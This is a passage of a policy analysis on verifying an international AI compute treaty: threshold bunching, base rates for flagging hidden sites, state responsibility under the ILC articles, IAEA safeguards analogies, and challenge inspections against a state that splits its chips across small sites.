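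An authority can also look for signs of avoidance among all holders at once. One sign is bunching, an excess of cases just below a threshold. To measure it, analysts estimate how many cases each size band would contain without the threshold, usually by extending the pattern from bands further away, and compare that estimate with the actual count. In this invented example, holders must declare any total above 1,000 H100-equivalents.

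| Holding | 700–750 | 750–800 | 800–850 | 850–900 | 900–950 | 950–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected holders | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 48 | 45 |
| Actual holders | 61 | 56 | 55 | 50 | 49 | 90 |

The last band has 45 more holders than expected, so about half of the 90 are probably there because of the threshold. The count doesn't show which half, or how they stayed below the threshold. Some may have hidden chips in another company, while others bought fewer, which the treaty allows.

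The best evidence of this kind comes from US mergers. Mergers too small to require notification are still subject to competition law, so the notification threshold works much like a declaration threshold for compute.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied drug companies that buy a rival's project in order to shut it down. Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than other acquired projects. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 50 a year, were of this kind, and these deals were disproportionately common just below the merger notification threshold. This is stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance than a simple count of deals below the threshold, because the bunching was greatest among deals whose buyers had the most to hide.

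*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports another study, which found bunching in the values of mergers generally. The deals just below the threshold had payment terms that gave the parties more discretion over the stated value. A count of chips at their rated speed leaves much less room for such discretion. Staying below the threshold can benefit the parties considerably. According to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, the authorities investigated about 8.4% of deals up to $50 million above the threshold and none of those below it, because nobody reported them.

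Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, instead compared the change among newly exempt deals with the change among other deals after the United States sharply raised its merger reporting threshold in 2001. The threshold had been around $10 million to $15 million. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to firms responding to weaker scrutiny. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that this doesn't show any harm to competition. The objection is fair, but it matters less for compute, where the question is whether firms change their behaviour when they no longer have to report.

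The evidence from cash deposits and data-centre permits is weaker. Neither the Treasury's auditors nor Floodlight estimated how many cases would fall just below the limit without deliberate splitting, and the tax investigators had picked their cases because they showed this pattern.

Estimating the expected number will be difficult for compute too, because owners of two standard servers hold exactly 16 H100s whether or not there is a threshold at 16. One solution is to see what happens when the threshold moves. If the authority lowered it to 8, owners who needed two servers would stay at 16 and declare them, while those avoiding a declaration would tend to move to 8. The authority would also need data on holdings below the threshold, which declarations don't contain but which it could get from the site register or from chip sales.

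### Ten hidden sites among ten thousand

When hidden sites are rare, a test for individual sites can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose a country has 10,000 small sites, of which 10 belong to a hidden group. A test catches 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 9 hidden sites and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so a flagged site has only about an 8% chance of being hidden.

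This result follows from how rare hidden sites are, not from a bad test, and it applies to real tests too. On undisguised jobs, Rahman and Tajdari recognised training from a chip's power use, temperature and similar readings 98.9% of the time, with 3.06% false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall in power that training causes about once a second. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with 1% false alarms. When the operator tried to hide the training, it still caught at least 87% of runs over a whole day, with 0.1% false alarms.

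The table applies these rates to the 10,000 sites, treating the hidden ones as the only ones that train models.

| Test | Hidden sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, one day, operator hiding | 9 | 10 | 47% |

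Reducing false alarms makes far more difference than catching one more hidden site. But the table overstates the value of the last three tests, because they detect training rather than splitting. A university legitimately training a small model would set them off, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other work with a similar rhythm can too. Repeating a test also adds false alarms. If the power meter has a 1% chance of a false alarm every five minutes, an honest site would set it off about three times a day.

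A second kind of evidence helps a great deal. If the authority gave the 109 flagged sites another test, equally accurate and independent of the first, about 8 hidden sites and 1 honest site would fail both. Two readings of the same power meter wouldn't be independent, because both could be wrong for the same reason. A power reading and a record of common ownership would be much closer to independent. An authority would probably gain more from cross-checking two ordinary sources than from perfecting one of them.

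### Whom to inspect

A flag with an 8% chance of being right can't justify a penalty, but it is a good reason to visit the site. An inspectorate choosing at random would need to visit nearly 2,600 of the 10,000 sites to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten hidden ones. If it chose among the 109 flagged sites, it would need only 30 visits.

If inspectors visit *n* of *N* sites at random, they will miss all *k* hidden ones with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, makes a similar calculation for the whole United States. He estimates that about 235,000 premises use enough electricity that a sixteen-chip site there would not stand out. A training run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 131 such sites, and about 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding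 at least one. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, so the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

Parshall compares these figures with the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety regulator OSHA carries out each year. They compare less favorably with the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024. His figures also assume that inspectors find the chips at every site that has them. Rahman warns that even if inspectors find the chips, they may not be able to prove that the site belongs to a larger network. Under an aggregation rule based on control, they would only need to establish who controls the chips.

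Most flagged owners will have done nothing wrong (about 100 of the 109 in the example), so the authority should start with the least intrusive step. It could first ask a flagged owner for purchase records and the names of its controllers, and visit only if the answer didn't match other records. It should also keep the list of flagged sites confidential, since honest owners could lose customers if it became public.

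Electricity records need particular care. Parshall describes how Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, about three times the typical household. The police were looking for cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued. A compute authority has little reason to look at homes, because a sixteen-chip site uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. It could limit its requests to business meters, since American law also allows searches of business records more readily than those of homes.

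Companies will worry more about their competitors. A record of how many chips a developer rents, and since when, could reveal a new model months before its release. The central body needs only quantities, dates and each customer's code number to add up the rentals. Seferis and Fist propose something close to this. The body would ask for a customer's name only when the total passed the threshold, and could delete smaller customers' records once they were older than the look-back window.

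## Why these rules bind firms but not a cheating state

An aggregation rule binds a firm because people outside the firm can enforce it. A national authority can demand the firm's records, and a court can fine the firm or make its staff testify. Neither loses anything if a firm that declared 900 H100-equivalents turns out to control 1,600.

Under a treaty, each government collects the declarations, keeps the register of company owners and runs the courts in its own country. Suppose one government's defence ministry sets up 100 companies, gives each 16 H100-equivalents, and uses all 1,600 to train a model in secret. The total exceeds the model clause's threshold of 1,000, but the same government runs every check that would catch a private owner.

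| Task | If a firm splits its compute | If the government splits its own |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the pieces | The national authority does it | The authority answers to the government that hid them |
| Finding the controller | The company register names a person | Officials can enter invented owners |
| Getting records | A court orders sellers and cloud providers to hand them over | Secrecy laws can forbid them to |
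| Getting witnesses | A court makes staff testify | Prosecutors can charge staff who talk |
| Punishing | Fines, prison or loss of a licence | Only other governments can impose a penalty |

The treaty addresses its rule to governments, so the government that has to apply the rule may also be the one breaking it. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan to gather chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for chips.

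The problem is less severe in countries where independent auditors, opposition parties or newspapers may have good reason to expose a government's secret programme. But military secrecy denies most of them access, whether or not the programme is lawful.

Barnett points out that even an honest state that has found and registered all its chips must convince its rivals that it has, and that this is hardest for military sites. Rivals can't tell from abroad whether a closed base holds no chips or a thousand.

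### What the law still requires

A government that cheats still breaks the law. Under the draft treaty, each party promises not to train above the limits or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. If the ministry in the example trained its model through front companies, the state would be in breach whether a court saw the companies as part of the government or as private firms the government had allowed to train.

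General international law fills in the details. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. They aren't a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. A state is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Three of the articles matter most for hidden compute:

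- Article 4 covers state organs, including ministries, armed forces and regional governments.
- Article 5 covers other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are acting in that capacity.
- Article 8 covers people and companies acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

A government also can't plead that its own law allowed the sites, because whether an act is wrongful depends on international law (Article 3). It can't plead that an army laboratory exceeded its orders either, since a state is responsible for its organs even when they disobey (Article 7).

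Article 8 is the hardest to apply. In a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did, because their general dependence on American support wasn't enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", though even this required more than paying for and equipping a group. The International Law Commission observed that the tribunal was deciding a different question, individual criminal responsibility. Under either test, a ministry's purchase of chips for a company doesn't by itself make the state responsible for what the company trains.

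The articles also contain something close to an aggregation rule. Under Article 15, a state can commit a breach through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs with the act that completes the series, but extends back to the first one. Suppose a treaty requires a declaration above 1,000 H100-equivalents and a state opens undeclared sites of 16 each. Sixty-two sites hold 992, so the breach occurs when it opens the sixty-third. Article 15 applies only if the treaty itself defines the series as wrongful, and a treaty that only sets a threshold for each site does not.

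### Counting the state as one holder

The articles attribute conduct, not chips, so they don't produce a total to compare with a threshold, even if a state has links to five holders.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Is the state responsible for what the holder does with them? |
|---|---|---|
| Army laboratory | 300 | Yes, under Article 4 |
| National weather service | 250 | Yes, under Article 4 |
| Contractor working on a ministry's instructions | 150 | Yes, for that work, under Article 8 |
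| State-owned telephone company | 400 | Usually only if the state directs the work |
| Private security firm with some police powers | 200 | Only while it uses those powers, under Article 5 |

Each holder has fewer than 1,000, so none would have to report if each declared separately. The model clause treats the state as a single person, so the first four holders count together and come to 1,100. The security firm's 200 would count only if the state could direct what they run.

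The best argument for counting this way is that a government can usually move computing work between its own bodies by giving an order. A weather service that runs forecasts today could run the army's jobs next month. Some public bodies, such as state universities, are more independent. Counting them will sometimes overstate what a government could use, but that mistake is tolerable in a declaration.

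Most governments can requisition private property in an emergency, so a definition of control that included this power would make the state the holder of every chip in the country. The model clause therefore counts only chips that the state owns or already has a contractual right to use.

None of this helps anyone find the chips. To use Article 8 against the ministry, another government would have to show that the ministry instructed the 100 companies, and those instructions are in the ministry's files. The International Court of Justice recognised this difficulty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 and let a state without access to another's territory rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But the court has no inspectors, and it can hear a dispute only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction.

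### How nuclear inspectors add up plutonium

Nuclear safeguards are the best model for checking a state that may be cheating, because they cover theft by the government itself. National regulators guard plutonium against criminals, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the government hasn't taken any for weapons.

The IAEA measures its task in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Critics consider these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn the plutonium into a weapon.

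A state could remove the 8 kg all at once, which safeguards experts call abrupt diversion, or gradually over a year or so, which they call protracted diversion. To detect either, inspectors draw up a material balance. They add what arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with the measured stock. If a plant starts the month with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If the measured stock is 109.3 kg, 0.7 kg is unaccounted for.

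That alone proves nothing, because nobody can measure plutonium perfectly. Some of it sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. Suppose measurement error typically puts each month's balance off by 0.5 kg in either direction, and inspectors investigate when the missing amount is more than three times the typical error. A state that removes 0.7 kg every month won't usually set off the alarm in any one month, but the running total eventually will.

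| Months added together | Plutonium removed | Typical error in the total | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 kg | 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg |
| 3 | 2.1 kg | 0.9 kg | 2.6 kg |
| 6 | 4.2 kg | 1.2 kg | 3.7 kg |
| 12 | 8.4 kg | 1.7 kg | 5.2 kg |

The losses grow faster than the error because random errors partly cancel out. After twelve months, the losses have grown twelvefold but the error only about three and a half times (the square root of 12). On average, the missing total passes the alarm level in the fifth month, well before the state has 8 kg.

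The method has two weaknesses. An instrument that always reads 0.5 kg too low can produce an apparent loss of 6 kg in a year, even though nobody has taken anything. The error also grows with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1%, the error can reach 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over about 25 years than its calculations predicted. Officials attributed the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the spent fuel had contained.

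The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on arithmetic alone. It also uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote.

### Judging the state as a whole

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on material that governments had declared, plant by plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had been visiting regularly. The declared material there was in order, but the programme used equipment and buildings that Iraq hadn't declared.

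In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it. The agency also began to assess each country as a whole. Its analysts ask how that state could get material for a weapon, then compare its declarations with trade records, satellite images, scientific publications and intelligence from other governments. If a state took 1 kg of plutonium from each of eight plants, analysts who assessed each plant separately might find eight minor discrepancies, whereas analysts who assessed the whole country would find a significant quantity. Russia and some other states have objected that this approach leaves too much to the agency's judgement and could be unfair. They have a point, but a cheating state could also learn from a fixed checklist what to avoid.

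North Korea shows both how well this can work and its limits. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Laboratory analysis of samples that inspectors took at the plant showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. American satellite images also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of these sites, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of the agency acting on intelligence from a member state. North Korea refused, announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

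The inspectors had discovered in less than a year that the declaration was false, using samples that North Korea had let them take at the declared plant. But they couldn't get into the two suspected waste sites.

### What counts as a significant quantity of chips

A significant quantity of compute has to specify a period of time, because a chip can keep working for years. The figures below are the number of H100s a state would have to hide to complete a training run, assuming 40% utilisation.

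| Training run | Finished in a year | Finished in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 975 |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 9,750 |
| 10^26 operations | 8,000 | 97,500 |

The last column resembles abrupt diversion. A state with 975 hidden H100s could do a run at the draft treaty's limit and return the chips well before the register's next 90-day update. In protracted diversion, it could report five chips a month as broken and have 80 hidden chips after sixteen months.

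Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one important respect, because an inspector can count them exactly and check their serial numbers. The count should match the records, so if a data centre has 1,000 chips on its books and 995 in its racks, five are really missing.

In most other respects, chips are harder to verify than plutonium. Plutonium leaves traces that a laboratory can analyse years later, which is how the IAEA caught North Korea, but a chip leaves no comparable trace once its logs are wiped. Plutonium also has to leave the plant before it can go into a bomb, whereas a declared chip can do prohibited training in its rack, so inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss it. To detect the training, they would have to monitor what the chips are running, and no device can yet do that reliably against a government. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's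 *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates of what it would take to develop one range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

The amount already missing is also far larger than any nuclear inspectorate has had to handle. Epoch AI's list of the largest holders does not show who owns about 4.5 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of those owners could be found, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If each is equivalent to an H100, those million chips could perform about 12,500 runs of 10^24 operations a year.

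### A declared national total and chip supplies

Each government could declare how many AI chips the country has and, separately, how many the state controls. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the total number of chips in use among the things an international system could verify, but adds that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

The declared total is useful because other countries can compare it with their own records. Suppose a country without chip factories starts the year with 50,000 chips, imports 12,000, exports 1,000 and destroys 2,000. It should have 59,000 at the end. A government hiding the defence ministry's 1,600 chips (assuming each is an H100) would declare imports of 10,400 and a closing stock of 57,400, and its own figures would balance. But the exporting countries' records would show 12,000. In this case, matching chip sales across borders can expose a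 state as it can a firm, because the state doesn't control the exporters' records.

The comparison doesn't reveal which sites have the chips, and it breaks down in three situations.

- The country makes its own chips. China already makes some notable ones, and nobody abroad has a second record of them. The draft treaty would therefore put inspectors in the factories.
- The chips arrived through smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already reached China this way. A government might hesitate to declare them, so the treaty should promise not to penalise earlier smuggling.
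- The chips arrived before the treaty. Barnett warns that states expecting restrictions might stockpile. A government that understates its opening stock by 1,600 can keep the same gap in its figures for ever.

The opening stock probably matters most. The IAEA's dispute with North Korea was also about the first declaration. Governments considering a treaty could start collecting sales records years before signing it.

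### Intelligence and informants

Other governments can also look for the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites the only means of physical detection usable without the suspected state's cooperation. Aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, and electricity records come from utilities that it may own or control.

A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. A state can therefore hide its chips from satellites by splitting them among containers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months. These estimates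 of what can be detected come from public research, so intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

Splitting the chips across sites doesn't hide the researchers, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Barnett suggests that a government might struggle to recruit such people for a secret programme unnoticed. Signs of recruitment are weaker evidence than a photograph of a data centre, and a state could use less famous researchers, but these signs don't depend on the size of each site.

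Intelligence can also be wrong, as American and British claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003. Governments that rely on another country's satellites may reasonably ask to see the evidence, and that country may refuse in order to protect its sources. The draft treaty has a division to receive such information and keep it confidential, but doesn't oblige anyone to supply it.

Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites can't see. The draft would offer them anonymous channels, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops them reporting, and have states give them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking another country, at every size of site down to 16 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful when a country searches its own territory.

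That seems optimistic for a closed country, where an engineer may have to get their family out of the country before telling anyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a reward from abroad could also look like payment for treason.

### Challenge inspections

Inspectors eventually have to visit a suspected site. Under the draft treaty, a government can request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activity, and the inspected state must give access within 24 hours of the decision. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Otherwise, two people with a van could empty a sixteen-chip site in an hour.

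Challenge inspections would be useful for confirming a tip but not for searching a whole country, because each country would face at most 20 a year. If ten hidden sites were scattered among 10,000 small ones, 20 random visits would have only a 2% chance of finding any of them. If intelligence narrowed the search to 100 sites that included all ten, the chance would be about 90%.

The decision procedure is a bigger weakness. The Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must also approve the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, makes inspections harder to block, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop them. Even so, no state had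 requested one by 2025, partly because a state that makes a mistaken accusation suffers diplomatically.

A compute treaty should at least deny the inspected state a vote. The United States and China might then refuse to join, which is presumably why the draft gives them a veto. Barnett finds some hope in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missile silos are large, few and purely military, whereas an inspector looking for chips might have to enter intelligence agencies and ordinary company offices.

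### Does an aggregation rule still help?

Supporters of aggregation rules can reply that the rules matter even against a state that ignores them. Under an aggregation rule, a government caught with small sites can't excuse them by saying that each was lawful, and other countries can respond without first arguing about what the treaty means.

This is right in principle, but it depends on how much the investigators find. Suppose an army has 100 undeclared sites with 16 H100-equivalents each, and foreign intelligence finds 20 of them, or 320 H100-equivalents in total.

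| Rule for the state's own compute | Sites that investigators must find to prove a breach | Is there a breach on the 20 sites found? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare any site above 16 | No number is enough | No |
| Declare everything if the total exceeds 1,000 | 63 | No |
| Declare every AI chip, with no minimum | 1 | Yes |

Under the middle rule, the government changes its excuse and says that 320 is all it has. Its accusers then have to find another 43 sites to prove otherwise. An aggregation rule with a threshold therefore helps little against a state that keeps its sites apart.

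The rule with no minimum is much stronger, and nuclear law already works roughly this way. Romania ran a secret weapons programme from 1978 until its government fell in 1989. In 1992 the new government invited the IAEA to inspect, and the agency established that the old government had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium without reporting it. That is one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, but it was still a breach because Romania should have declared it.

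Requiring a state to declare all its chips would also make informants more useful. A technician who looks after two servers in an army basement does not know how many the state has elsewhere, and so cannot tell whether it has passed a threshold. Under this rule, the technician would only have to report that one site, and the treaty body could check whether it had been declared.

Firms should keep their threshold of 1,000, since a national authority can add up their holdings across sites. Governments could fairly complain that listing every military chip would help their enemies choose targets. They could instead deposit a sealed list and open only the entry for a site under challenge. A missing entry would prove a breach, and the other locations would stay secret.

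Proof of a breach also has legal consequences. Under the International Law Commission's articles, an injured state may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise break its own obligations to the offender. For example, it could suspend a promise to supply chips. The draft treaty goes much further, letting parties sabotage or destroy hardware as a last resort.

How much a government fears these responses depends on where it gets its chips. A country that imports all of them is fairly likely to be caught, because exporters keep records, and it could then lose its supply within weeks. The United States and China could veto any collective penalty under the draft. China also makes some of its own chips, and the United States designs most of the world's. For each of them, the main deterrent would be the other's reaction.
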